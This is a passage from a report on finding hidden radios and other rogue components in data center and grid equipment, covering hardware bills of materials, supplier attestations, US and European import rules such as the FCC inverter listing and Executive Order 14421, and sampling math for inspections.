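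Sources also disagree about whether removing the SIM solves the problem. Yutong has told worried customers that they can remove the card without affecting how the bus runs, and Bus-News reported that doing so "immediately severs connectivity". But Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, wrote that the test had not demonstrated this. The testers had only suggested isolating the whole communication module. Tjomsland was one of the outside specialists on the project, so this correction carries weight. They also pointed out that a hidden embedded SIM, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a satellite signal could provide another way in. They said it was already clear that the answer would not be as simple as removing the SIM, and that further tests in fall 2026 would examine the question.

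Ruter kept its Chinese buses. It now monitors and delays incoming signals so that staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus. It is also developing firewalls and setting stricter requirements for new purchases. This was fairly easy on the Yutong bus because only one connection led to its critical systems. A data center owner could do something similar with a documented modem in a chiller or generator if the manufacturer's service contract allows it.

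Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Norwegian transport ministry proposed security guidance for buyers and an exemption from zero-emission rules where security requires it, but did not propose a ban.

Yutong and its dealer Pelican said that software updates in Britain require an in-person visit to the vehicle, routeone reported in *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025). The same manufacturer's products can evidently be updated differently in different countries, so an owner can't assume that a foreign test describes its own equipment.

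A review that Movia commissioned from the consultancy EY found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. According to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*, EY used questionnaires and documents and tested no buses, so its finding is weaker evidence about remote access than a physical test would be. Movia still plans to tighten its security, as Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reported in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*.

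## What does a hardware bill of materials contain, and can it expose a hidden part?

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) is a structured list of the parts in a product, with their makers and places of origin. Manufacturers have long used such lists to plan production, but giving them to customers as a security measure is much newer. Unlike a radio survey, which finds a modem only when it transmits, an HBOM can reveal one that has never transmitted, but only if whoever wrote the list knew about the modem and included it.

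The main US guidance is CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), written by a government and industry working group with chairs from Verizon, HP and NASA. The framework is voluntary for suppliers and buyers. It does not settle what right a customer has to receive an HBOM, or which contract clauses would secure one from an unwilling supplier.

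### Seven kinds of information

The framework sorts its data fields into seven categories and links them to three purposes. Compliance means checking a product against laws and contract rules, such as a ban on a particular company's parts. Security means checking for known flaws, counterfeits and untrusted companies. Availability means checking whether the closure of one factory could stop deliveries.

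| Field category | Contents | Purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The list's author and dates; the product's name, number and supplier | All three |
| Finished product details | Hardware, software or firmware version | Compliance, security |
| Entity name | Companies that made the product and its components | All three |
| Entity location | Headquarters, factories and chip-testing sites | All three, though not for spotting counterfeits |
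| Component information | Part numbers, description and type | All three |
| Component details | Component version and data sheet | Compliance, security |
| Production details | Quantity, date code, lead time and the share bought from each supplier | Mainly availability |

A buyer who requests only the framework's security fields will miss some that help in a search for rogue components. The framework's definitions assign quantity and date code only to availability. If the list omits quantities, a drive with two memory chips of a listed type will match it even when the design calls for one. Date codes help to spot parts added later, and are most useful if the list covers a particular production batch. The framework also has no field for a part's position on the board or for whether it can transmit. Buyers can add fields, so it makes sense for an owner to request all four.

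The framework covers firmware only briefly. A supplier can give the firmware's version and provider, but the framework does not cover provenance, meaning where the code came from and who handled it. An HBOM could therefore be accurate for a device with the correct hardware but harmful firmware.

### Lists inside lists

Most products contain assemblies that somebody else built. The framework therefore gives each assembly its own list, which the product's list refers to. In CISA's example, a product contains an assembly, a kit and two single components. The kit contains another assembly, so describing the product takes four lists.

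A pump drive's manufacturer might buy the drive's communication card complete from another company. If the drive's bill of materials stops at "communication card", it is accurate but doesn't show that the card contains a cellular modem with its own processor, memory and firmware. CISA warns that an assembly can hide important information and advises buyers to make sure the list goes deep enough.

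Listing every resistor would be excessive, however. In *Supply Chain Risk Management*, Pattanayak, Lopez and colleagues recommend including at least the "logic-bearing" components, which compute, store data or communicate. A drive might have a few dozen of these. An owner worried about radios should also list antennas and SIM sockets, even though they contain no logic.

The lists for individual machines can also be nested in a list for a whole facility. *Substation Bill of Materials* (2025) applies this idea to an electrical substation, and a data center owner could do the same with the lists for its drives, chillers and UPS units.

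### Formats and adoption since 2023

An owner with thousands of machines needs lists that software can search. The two main formats both began as formats for listing software. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, can already hold hardware and software lists together, along with information about known flaws. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, is still adding hardware support. SPDX (2026) published a first release candidate of version 3.1 in January, which covers hardware and supply chains, but warned that some features might change. No final version seems to have appeared by August. The SPDX hardware profile can record each handover of a device from one company to the next.

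Converting between formats can lose information. In 2023, CISA compared its fields with those in the two formats and found that neither had a direct equivalent for the location of a component's factory.

Official guidance on hardware has moved more slowly than guidance on software. CISA and several foreign agencies updated the recommended contents of software lists in July 2026, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The 2023 hardware framework does not appear to have a successor. *Former CISA SBOM official previews new Hardware Bill of Materials effort* (Sara Friedman, 2025) reported that Allan Friedman, who had led CISA's work on software lists, was planning a new hardware effort at the Institute for Security and Technology. He said people in government had assumed that hardware lists must exist because software lists did.

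Demand for hardware bills of materials is growing. A July 2025 Pentagon memo requires vendors for the Golden Dome missile-defense program to supply complete bills of materials, including hardware, according to a legal article on Mondaq. *Securing Battery Energy Storage Systems from Cyberthreats* (2025), by the consultancy Brattle, recommends that buyers of battery storage require verified lists. Google, Microsoft and IBM gave presentations at a January 2026 workshop on tracing chips, according to GlobalPlatform's *Semiconductor Supply Chain Traceability at NIST* (2026). These examples don't show that makers of pumps and inverters can meet the demand. Southern Company's experience is better evidence on that question, because most suppliers could not provide lists for its substation equipment.

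### A pump drive, part by part

Suppose the supplier of a chilled-water pump drive lists six important parts, but an inspector opens one drive and identifies seven. The part numbers here are invented.

| Declared part | Part found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control processor CP-100 | CP-100 | Match |
| Communications processor NP-20 | NP-20 | Match |
| Wired network chip ET-5 | ET-5 | Match |
| Transistor driver GD-3 | GD-3 | Match |
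| Memory chip MM-64 | MK-64, from another maker | Approved substitute |
| Current-measurement chip AD-12 | Marked AD-12, but the silicon has another maker's logo | Re-marked chip |
| None | Cellular module LT-4 | Unlisted radio |

The four matches show only that the part numbers agree. A hardware Trojan inside the control processor would also produce a match.

The memory chip differs from the one on the list, but the supplier's records show that it approved the MK-64 as a replacement before it built this drive. The inspector should still check what else the new chip can do. If the supplier had written the approval only after the inspector asked, it would be much weaker evidence.

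The current-measurement chip passes if the inspector compares only part numbers. The mismatch appears only when a laboratory opens the package. The chip is most likely a counterfeit that the drive manufacturer bought unknowingly. It is still worth investigating, because the drive relies on it to measure the motor's current.

The cellular module isn't on the hardware bill of materials, so the supplier's declaration contradicts what the drive contains. The supplier now has to correct the list or explain how the module got there. Without the list, the inspector would have only an unfamiliar part with several possible innocent explanations. Either answer from the supplier is useful, but the inspector still has to test whether the module works and what it can reach.

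The list can also expose an alteration made to every unit at the factory, which a comparison with a reference unit from the same production line would not. If all 200 of an owner's drives contained the module, the list would still lack it, so opening any one drive and comparing its parts with the list would reveal the discrepancy.

### What the list can do by itself

A supplier's list can omit a radio hidden in a drive because the supplier is dishonest or because the supplier doesn't know the radio is there. A contract factory or someone in a warehouse may have added it, for example. The buyer receives the same list in either case, and would also receive it if the drive had no radio, so the list would not raise suspicion about an unopened drive.

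Pesce (2026) writes in *OEM Cybersecurity* that a component missing from a list of a car's software produces no warnings, so an incomplete list looks just like a complete and clean one. Wyckhouse (2026), in *EO 14421 Implementation*, imagines two battery controllers with identical paperwork, only one of which has cellular support in its firmware. Pesce and Wyckhouse both work for Finite State, which sells firmware analysis and benefits if buyers distrust paperwork, but their logic is sound.

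A hardware bill of materials can, on its own, reveal risks in the parts it declares. When researchers find a flaw in a cellular modem, as they did in the SIM7600G, an owner can search the lists for every machine whose list includes that model, without opening a cabinet. The owner can also look up the listed processors to see which have a built-in radio.

An HBOM also keeps some of its value when rules change. CISA points out that a supplier's statement of compliance is good only for the date it was made, because governments keep adding companies to their restricted lists. An owner can check an old HBOM against the new names, but has to know which names refer to the same company. For example, Hytera, which is subject to US government purchasing restrictions, also sells equipment under the brand PowerTrunk.

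### Two units of the same product

*Comparing Bills of Materials* (Tate, Jones and colleagues, 2024), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is the best public test of this kind of comparison. It compares the parts lists of two units of the same unnamed product. The first list had 156 components and the second had 169. When matched by name, 35 components appeared only in the first list and 46 only in the second, roughly a quarter of each.

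The team was surprised to find that one of the unmatched components was a whole circuit board. They don't explain what it did or why only one unit had it. It may well have been an ordinary revision, but it shows that the differences between two units sold as the same product can go well beyond small parts such as resistors.

The other differences arose because someone had copied a part number incorrectly, the factory had switched to an equivalent part, or one list gave a longer version of the same name. Part numbers often vary in length this way. For example, "AD7579" refers to a family of chips from Analog Devices, while "AD7579JN" specifies one temperature range, accuracy and package. Both names are correct, but a simple comparison treats them as different parts.

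The team first tried software that looks for similar names, but it suggested 743 possible matches, too many to be useful. They then treated each list as a diagram of which component sits on which board, and accepted similar names only in corresponding places. This cut the number of matches to 21 and made the extra board easy to see. An owner should therefore insist on a nested list, because a flat one doesn't show which board each component sits on.

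The two units also had partly different suppliers. One contained parts from 17 companies and the other from 14, with 13 in common. A buyer who had checked only the companies behind the first unit would have missed one behind the second.

A contradiction between the list and the equipment is weaker evidence than it first appears, at least until the inspector has ruled out clerical errors. A wrong final letter in a part number is probably a typing mistake, but a cellular module in a position that the list leaves empty is much harder to explain as a clerical error.

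A supplier's list also saves time because, as Pattanayak and colleagues note, confirming a listed part is faster than discovering an unknown one, identifying it and working out whether it belongs there. A laboratory could spend that time on the few parts that don't match the list.

### Trade secrets and silent sub-suppliers

Manufacturers object that a parts list reveals how they build a product and whom they buy from. OODA Loop's *What Do You Know About HBOM?*, a summary of talks by Allan Friedman, predicts resistance because companies treat their supplier relationships as a competitive advantage. Friedman responds that lists should convey risk without exposing trade secrets.

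An inspector needs actual part numbers, not a risk score, to check a drive against its hardware bill of materials. Part numbers are not very secret, since a competitor can buy the drive and read most of them off the boards. Lead times and the share bought from each supplier are more sensitive, but an inspector doesn't need them to find a hidden radio. An owner can leave them out of the request and ask for a list of only the logic-bearing parts, antennas and SIM sockets.

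If the manufacturer still refuses, an independent laboratory could hold the full list and tell the owner only about discrepancies. This would also keep the list away from intruders looking for equipment with a known flaw. The arrangement seems workable, but someone has to pay the laboratory and both sides have to trust it. *Energy Sector SBOM and HBOM Quarterly Working Group* (Erbes and Tate, 2025) still listed what manufacturers should share with equipment owners as an unsolved problem.

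Sub-suppliers are a harder problem. The drive manufacturer may be willing to disclose everything it knows, but the company that makes its communication card may refuse to say what is on the card. A large data center operator has some influence over the drive manufacturer but probably very little over the card maker.

The sub-supplier could send its list directly to the laboratory, so that the drive manufacturer never sees it. If the sub-supplier doesn't, the drive's list should mark the card's contents as unknown rather than leave them out, so that the inspector knows which assembly to open first. If the card is full of resin, the inspector may not learn much more by opening it, and the owner has to decide whether to accept the card or choose one from another company.

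### Substitutions and repairs

Frequent substitutions can make a list wrong within months. A supplier can deal with this by listing approved substitutes and the date it started using each one. The framework has no dedicated field for these, but the parties can add one. Buyers can also request a new list when the product's version changes, as CISA suggests, or for each large delivery.

A long list of substitutes makes it easier for a different chip to pass the comparison where a chip is expected, but an additional module still counts as a mismatch. The risk is greater when the substitute is a processor with a built-in radio, because it adds a radio without changing the number of parts. The supplier should therefore report any new communication function along with the part number.

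The CISA framework describes a product at the time of sale, but facility equipment may run for 15 years or more, and repairs can change its parts throughout that time. Kuehlmann (2024), in *CISA HBOM Framework Doesn't Go Far Enough*, argued that tracking must continue after manufacture. Kuehlmann runs Cycuity, a chip-security company, so this is partly a sales argument, but it is hard to dispute for a drive that will outlast several of its circuit boards.

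Suppose a technician replaces a failed communication board in the drive's fourth year, and the new revision has a Wi-Fi chip. If nobody updates the bill of materials, the next inspector will find an unlisted radio and spend days investigating an ordinary repair. After a few such cases, staff may start to dismiss every mismatch as bad paperwork, including one caused by a rogue part.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Equipment Assessment Guide* (2025) has technicians check power-grid devices for attached hardware that the documents don't show, such as cellular modems. They also update the record of a device's approved settings after a legitimate change. An owner could keep parts lists up to date in the same way, by requiring a list with every replacement board and having the technician photograph both sides of the board before fitting it.

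## What do supplier attestations and import rules add?

A parts list is only as reliable as the supplier who writes it, but a buyer can use the purchase contract to penalize the supplier for a false list. An attestation is a supplier's signed statement about a product, its parts or its ownership, with legal consequences if it is false. It does not detect rogue components, so it matters only when an inspection or an incident contradicts it.

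Import rules keep some equipment off the market before anyone has inspected it. The United States adopted two large ones in summer 2026. Both restrict equipment mainly based on where it was made or who controls its maker, and neither requires anyone to inspect the inside of the equipment.

### What a buyer can put in the contract

For an owner worried about hidden radios, the most important clause in an attestation states that the product contains no communication parts except those on a declared list. The definition of a communication part should include a radio built into a processor, a module disabled at the factory and an empty slot for a module. Otherwise a supplier could truthfully say that a drive has no working modem when a firmware update alone would enable one. The buyer should also resist the qualifier "to the supplier's knowledge", which lets a supplier sign truthfully without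 ever asking what is on its communication card.

Solar manufacturers in Australia already sign something similar. To get a product on the Clean Energy Council's list, a manufacturer signs the *Product Manufacturer and Importer Declaration*, confirming that its test reports, photographs and technical data are truthful. The manufacturer remains responsible even if other companies design or make the product. It must also report design changes before the altered products go to Australian customers, and accept that the council may test or audit products at random. A data center owner could use all of these terms and add the one about radios.

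A change notice is more useful before shipment, when the buyer can still object or ask for a sample. After that, it only helps explain what an inspector has already found. The notice should cover firmware and any new function, as well as part numbers.

The SunSpec Alliance, an industry group that certifies how solar and battery equipment communicates, requires suppliers to report such changes. Its *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance* (2026) adds that the certification records the firmware's name, version and checksum (a kind of hash), and that companies sign the documents under penalty of perjury. The checksum is probably more useful to an inspector than the signature, because it can reveal that a unit is running different firmware. SunSpec describes its hardware inventory as only partial and says full coverage would need a formal requirement for a hardware bill of materials.

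Perjury is also hard to prove, because a prosecutor has to show that the person who signed knew the statement was false. Under an unqualified contractual warranty, the buyer generally has to show only that the statement was wrong. This may be the most valuable thing a contract adds, because none of the public cases of undocumented parts has produced proof of intent.

Audit rights help the owner hold the supplier to its statement. The contract should let the owner choose units from normal deliveries, send them to an independent laboratory, copy their firmware and keep the warranty on unopened units. It should also give the supplier a deadline, perhaps ten working days, to explain any part that isn't on the list. A drive manufacturer cannot promise access to another company's factory, so it needs matching terms in its contracts with the companies that make its boards.

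*Remedies* are often the weakest part of the contract. The owner will want the supplier to pay for the investigation, replace every affected unit and accept the owner's right to refuse further deliveries. But suppliers normally cap their liability and exclude lost revenue. Suppose 200 drives cost $3 million and the contract caps liability at that price. If an outage costs the owner $1 million a day, its losses reach the cap after three days. A foreign manufacturer may also have few assets that a domestic court can reach. The owner could hold back 10% of the price, or $300,000, until the inspections are finished, which is easier than suing for the money.

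Attestation terms work best on suppliers that are honest or at least motivated by profit. They give an honest supplier a reason to question its sub-suppliers, and they give one that only wants to save money on paperwork a reason to be careful. They would do little to deter a company acting on a government's orders. A refusal to sign is useful information whatever the supplier's motives, though it may only reflect a lawyer's caution.

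### Two existing obligations, and whether data centers have them

Texas's 2021 Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act forbids a business to sign an agreement that would give another company direct or remote access to critical infrastructure in the state if the business knows that company is owned, controlled or headquartered in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. The act's definition of critical infrastructure includes the electric grid, communication systems and water treatment, but does not name data centers.

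In 2023 the legislature added an attestation requirement. Companies that register with ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, must report purchases of critical grid equipment from the designated companies and attest that the purchases will not give those companies access to the equipment or control of it. A data center that only buys electricity from a retailer normally doesn't register, but one that sells power from its own generators or batteries may have to register and make the attestation.

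Both the act and the attestation exempt access that the owner allows for warranty and support. Manufacturers usually provide that support through a remote service modem, so an owner could have a working modem with a link to a Chinese manufacturer and still comply. The exemption is there for a practical reason: complex equipment needs its manufacturer's help. But it means the Texas attestation is about permission and provides little information about the hardware.

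CIP-013, the supply-chain standard for the North American high-voltage grid, became mandatory in October 2020 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2021). It requires grid companies to have a plan for managing supplier risks to their more important computer systems. The plan must cover six subjects, including how vendors report security incidents and disclose known weaknesses, and how the company checks that software is genuine and controls vendors' remote access. The standard does not require a hardware bill of materials or a teardown. Contract terms are also outside the scope of enforcement, so a grid company can comply even if it asks for a clause and fails to get it.

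The grid standards apply to registered users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system. Policy Risk's *Cyber Shields for Power Grid Get Routine Three-Year Extension* reports that a 2026 Federal Register notice based its estimates on 1,492 such entities in the United States. A data center is ordinarily a customer, not a registered entity. A campus that owns a large power plant or a transmission line may have to register, but the standards would then cover the systems that affect the grid, not the drives on its chilled-water pumps.

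An owner can still copy the useful parts of CIP-013 into its own purchasing rules. The clauses on remote access and on checking software suit a UPS or chiller controller well enough.

### The FCC's inverter listing

On July 28, 2026, the FCC added foreign-produced power inverters to its Covered List, a register of communications equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list cannot get new authorizations.

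The restriction therefore applies to new models. Companies can keep importing and selling models that the FCC had already authorized, and owners can keep using the inverters they have, according to Steptoe's *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters to the Covered List* (2026). A data center under construction in 2027 could lawfully install a foreign inverter designed in 2024, and the listing would not block that model if it contained an undocumented radio.

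An inverter counts as "foreign-produced" unless it is made in the United States and domestic components exceed 65% of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Cost is a poor guide to security. In an inverter with $3,000 of components, a $30 cellular module accounts for 1% of the cost, so it could come from anywhere without changing the inverter's status, unless another rule excluded its maker.

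The connectivity test changed within a month. The July definition covered inverters that could communicate through "Wi-Fi, cellular, Bluetooth, or other similar connections". In *It Happened* (2026), the law firm Stoel Rives argued that "similar" probably meant wireless, so large inverters connected only by cable might not be covered. On August 20 the FCC revised the definition to include wired Ethernet.

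The same revision also exempted inverters that qualify for a federal tax credit for domestic manufacturing, and limited the listing to inverters meant to run in parallel with the utility grid. Broadband Breakfast reported that standalone rectifiers, which only turn alternating current into direct current, are excluded too.

The Department of War's reason was that inverters off the grid have only "local impacts". That is reasonable for an inverter in a remote cabin, but a local failure is what a data center operator fears most. On a gigawatt campus, the effects might not stay local either. A fault or an attack that switched many UPS units to battery at once could disturb the grid, as the sudden loss of data center demand in Virginia did, even if none of the units exported power.

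The FCC has waived its restrictions on software updates until at least January 1, 2029, for inverters authorized before July 28, 2026. According to Stoel Rives, the waiver does not cover hardware changes. In principle, the limit on hardware changes helps inspectors, since two units of an old model should differ less. It may also tempt a manufacturer to replace an obsolete chip without disclosing it, so buyers have good reason to insist on change notices.

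### Conditional Approval and its bill of materials

A manufacturer of a covered inverter can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a Conditional Approval, which would exempt the product. Applications are due by January 1, 2028. According to Steptoe, applicants must disclose owners with at least 5% of the company, directors' nationalities, any foreign government influence, a detailed bill of materials, and the country of origin of every component and of the firmware. They must also say who is responsible for software updates and present a dated plan for manufacturing in the United States.

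This is one of the few US rules that require a detailed parts list for power equipment. The list goes to the government, and the process doesn't give buyers a copy. Buyers still benefit indirectly, because a manufacturer that has applied can no longer say it has no such list. They could ask for the same list, without the commercially sensitive figures, as a condition of purchase.

It is less clear whether anyone checks the list. According to Stoel Rives, the guidance contains no code audit and no way for a manufacturer to show that outsiders cannot manipulate its device. The firm calls the process an onshoring test. SunSpec is more hopeful and considers its cybersecurity certifications relevant evidence, but it sells those certifications. It also acknowledges that the FCC has not explained how it will weigh software against domestic manufacturing. The published requirements support the law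 firm's reading. A company could truthfully list a cellular modem, promise to build a factory in the United States and win approval without anyone testing what the modem can do.

A company officer must certify that the application is complete and accurate. If the company knowingly misrepresents something, it loses the approval and cannot apply again. For a manufacturer that depends on American sales, this is a serious penalty, probably more serious than a capped damages claim. But the certification is another attestation, and an officer who doesn't know about a hidden part can sign it in good faith.

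Buyers can request a simpler statement now. Every applicant for an FCC authorization must certify that its equipment is not covered, which for a connected inverter means taking a position on where it was made. Stoel Rives advises buyers to ask for these certifications. They are worth having, although they concern the product's status under the rules and not whether it contains extra parts.

### Did the government cite a discovered part?

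The FCC's two notices cite only ordinary remote connectivity and dependence on foreign supply, which DLA Piper (2026) also identifies as a focus of the July determination. The executive order that followed in August doesn't mention the discovery of a rogue component either, and says only that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors".

The think tank FDD (2026), which supports the restrictions, wrote that modern inverters allow remote access "including via embedded Chinese-produced cellular radios and other communication devices". This is true of many documented products, but FDD reported no new find. PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* reported that the listing came months after the Energy Department's inspection had found no evidence of malicious communication equipment.

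The public case for the listing is based on what connected inverters can do, though the government may also have classified evidence. That capability is a legitimate basis for a rule, but it does not confirm the earlier reports about rogue devices.

### Executive Order 14421

The broader of the two measures, Executive Order 14421, lets the Secretary of Energy block the purchase, import, transfer or installation of foreign-produced equipment for the bulk-power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the power stations that keep it reliable. President Trump signed the order on August 26, 2026. It was first numbered 14420, and law firms' articles from that week often use the old number.

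The ban applies to a transaction only after the secretary makes two findings. The first is that a company or country of concern designed, made or supplied the equipment, an important component, its firmware or its remote-access service. The second is that the transaction poses an undue risk of harm such as sabotage, or another unacceptable risk to national security. Countries under a US arms embargo count as countries of concern, which would include China, and the secretary can add others. The department can also grant licenses, accept protective measures as a condition of approval and publish a list of prequalified products and vendors.

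The order names far more data center equipment than the FCC's listing covers.

| Equipment | FCC listing after August 20 | Named in Executive Order 14421 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery inverter that supplies the grid | Covered if foreign-produced, connected and a new model | Yes |
| UPS that cannot run in parallel with the grid | Excluded | Yes, if it supports critical infrastructure |
| Backup generator | Outside the listing | Yes |
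| Programmable logic controller | Outside the listing | Yes |
| Substation transformer | Outside the listing | Yes |
| Variable-frequency drive for a pump | Normally excluded | No |
| Chiller | Outside the listing | No |

The order covers equipment on its list only if it is used in the bulk-power system's substations, control rooms or generating stations. The order's definition of that system includes transmission lines of 69 kilovolts or more and excludes local distribution. Morgan Lewis' *Bulk power system executive order adds a new grid supply chain compliance layer* (2026) notes that the order uses this definition instead of the similar one in federal electricity law.

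A gigawatt campus takes its power at well over 69 kilovolts, so the order probably covers the transformers and relays in its main substation. It is less clear whether the order covers a UPS beside the server hall. The UPS runs at a few hundred volts and is not in a substation or power station, but the order expressly lists UPS systems that support critical infrastructure. The order also excludes items with broader uses unrelated to its security concerns, which might remove an ordinary controller on a cooling pump. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the order creates "significant uncertainty" for data center developers, which seems right as far as its scope is concerned.

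The order also covers equipment already in place on August 26. Once the department makes its risk findings, it can require owners to identify, isolate, monitor, disconnect or remove such equipment. Before ordering a disconnection or replacement, it must consider safety, reliability and whether a secure substitute is available, and it can let the owner do the work in phases. Pillsbury (2026) advises companies to decide in their contracts who pays for delay, substitution and repair, and to start mapping their installed equipment. Good parts lists would make that mapping much easier.

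### The Energy Department's questions

The order gives the department 120 days to publish its rules, which makes them due around December 24, 2026. The department does not appear to have published them by early December, so owners still lack an official list of covered companies and a clear answer about the server hall.

The Department of Energy promised "a predictable path forward" for existing equipment and future purchases in *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026). Its request for information opened on September 9 and closed a month later. McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) lists the topics, which include tracing supply chains, criteria for prequalifying vendors, and possible model contracts and data standards. A good model contract would help data center owners even if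 the executive order does not bind them.

The questions about installed equipment are closer to the problem of hidden parts. *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), by the utility-security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes four of them. The department asked which records owners keep, such as the manufacturer, country of manufacture, firmware version and routes for remote access. It also asked what is usually missing from these records and how to validate a machine's origin without them. Finally, it asked how to verify, for example through reporting and testing, that protective measures keep working.

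The record fields in Ampyx's account all describe the machine as a whole. They do not include a list of the parts inside, and an owner could hardly validate the origin of a communication card without one. The question about testing is more promising, but it concerns measures an owner has already applied, such as network separation, rather than opening new equipment to see whether it matches its documents. The final rules could still require both a parts list and this kind of inspection.

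### The order of 2020

An earlier federal attempt at import rules began on May 1, 2020, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13920, *Securing the United States Bulk-Power System*. That July, in a document with the same title, *Securing the United States Bulk-Power System* (2020), the Department of Energy asked companies how they found and reduced weaknesses in their supply chains. By October the department was late with its proposed rule and still reviewing 98 comments, according to the trade magazine POWER, which described "crippling uncertainty" about buying components.

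In December 2020 the department issued a narrower order barring some utilities that serve critical defense sites from buying certain Chinese equipment. The next administration suspended it within weeks. The Department of Energy (2021) revoked it effective April 20, 2021, shortly before the emergency declaration it relied on was due to expire.

The new order is broader. Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* (2026) highlights that the order covers software and vendors' remote access. But the order also depends on an emergency declaration, which lapses after a year unless the president renews it. An owner who wants notice of part changes throughout a pump drive's life needs a contract that requires it, because the federal rule may not remain in force after the next election.

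### Judging the equipment or its origin

Industry groups mostly accept the order's aim but dispute its method. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports their view that restrictions should depend on function and capability, and that rules based on geography are misdirected and threaten investment. SunSpec argues that signed firmware, encrypted connections and strict limits on who can log in reduce the risk from any inverter, wherever it was made, and that an American inverter without them is easy to attack.

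*Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (Walton, 2026) reports that grid equipment manufacturers think the rules need to be clearer about software and digital products, whose country of origin can be hard to determine. A controller might be sold under a German brand, assembled in Malaysia, and contain an American processor and a Chinese radio module. Restrictions also cause delays and raise costs when equipment is scarce. The Chamber of Commerce complained in 2021 that the earlier order had created an "artificially-constrained supply chain", and large transformers have become much harder to get since then.

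The government's reply is in the order itself, which finds a threat in individual transactions and also "when transactions are considered as a class". A company that can remotely update hundreds of thousands of inverters poses a large risk to the grid, even if every unit passes inspection and any one of them poses only a small risk. The Office of Rep. Fulcher made a related argument in its December 2025 letter, urging the Commerce Department to act against critical grid components from "adversarial nations" and warning against depending on them.

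Import rules based on a supplier's ownership address a risk that bench tests can't assess, although ownership is a crude measure of it. A laboratory can establish what a drive contains today, but not what its manufacturer will send in next year's firmware, or whether a government will order the manufacturer to send it. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Strict technical controls don't remove the risk, because a valid firmware signature shows only that the update came from the manufacturer.

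The FCC's listing, however, fits the argument poorly because it applies to Swiss and Japanese inverters as much as to Chinese ones. Stoel Rives also notes that a foreign-owned company's American-made product may not be covered if enough of its parts are domestic. The executive order fits better because its criteria include who controls the supplier and who provides the software and remote access. Neither measure helps much with a part that someone added in a warehouse, or with a counterfeit chip in a domestic product.

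The department could combine the two approaches, because the order leaves the criteria for prequalified equipment open. It could require a vendor to pass an ownership review and also supply a hardware bill of materials, accept random teardowns and report changes. This would be slower and more expensive than either test alone, but it would be the first federal import rule in this area to require checks of the equipment's internal components.

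### European measures

European law focuses more on how products and operators behave. pv magazine reported that the trade group SolarPower Europe called for strict cybersecurity rules for solar infrastructure after the Danish discovery in 2025. The EU already had two broader laws. One of them, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for almost all connected products sold in the EU, including drives and controllers. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited weaknesses since September 2026, and most other duties begin in December 2027. They will have to keep an inventory of each product's software but not of its hardware.

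The other law, NIS2, requires companies that provide data center services to manage risks from their suppliers. It therefore applies to commercial data centers in Europe, while most American ones have no such requirement. A company that runs a data center only for its own use may not be covered. Operators choose which measures are suitable, so the law does not guarantee that they will ask suppliers whether their equipment contains a radio.

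Lithuania's rule is narrower. Since 2025 it has restricted remote access by companies from countries it considers hostile, including China, to the control systems of larger solar, wind and battery installations. Owners can keep the equipment if they cut off that access. This is cheaper than replacing inverters and addresses documented connections directly, but it works only if the owner knows about every connection. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed going further by allowing restrictions on components from high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, which would bring the EU closer to the American approach.

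## How many units must be inspected?

An owner can't tell from contracts and import rules what is inside a particular cabinet, so it still has to open some of its equipment. It can't tear down every unit, because a unit should not return to service after a full teardown. The number it has to open depends mainly on how many were altered, and ranges from one if the alteration is factory-wide to nearly all if only one unit is altered.

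### The chance of missing every altered unit

Suppose a delivery contains N units, k of them have an alteration, and an inspector picks n at random. The chance that the sample misses every altered unit is

P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, ignoring order. The denominator is the number of samples the inspector could draw, and the numerator is the number containing only units from the N − k sound ones. If one of five drives has been altered and an inspector opens two, there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs. Six of these leave out the altered drive, so the chance of missing it is 60%.

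The table applies the formula to 1,000 units. It assumes that the inspector always recognizes an alteration in an open unit.

| Altered units out of 1,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance of including at least one | Chance of including at least one in 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 2% |
| 10 | 258 | 18% |
| 100 | 29 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% |

The size of the delivery matters little if the share of altered units stays the same. When 10% of the units are altered, a 95% chance of finding at least one of them takes 27 inspections in a delivery of 200 units, 29 in a delivery of 1,000, and 29 in a delivery of a million. But someone making a targeted alteration needs to alter only a set number of units, perhaps only one, and a single altered unit gets harder to find as the delivery grows.

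Chip researchers have the same problem, because examining a chip with the best microscopes destroys it. *TPAD* (2015) considers a batch of 100,000 chips with 50 altered and a batch of 10,000 with five altered, so the altered share is 0.05% in both. For a 99% chance of finding an altered chip, the laboratory would have to destroy about 9% of the large batch but about 60% of the small one (the paper gives 8% and 58%). If only one chip in a batch were altered, the laboratory would have to destroy 99% of the batch. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) also warns that a chip factory might alter only part of a batch, so destroying a few chips would not show that the rest were unaltered.

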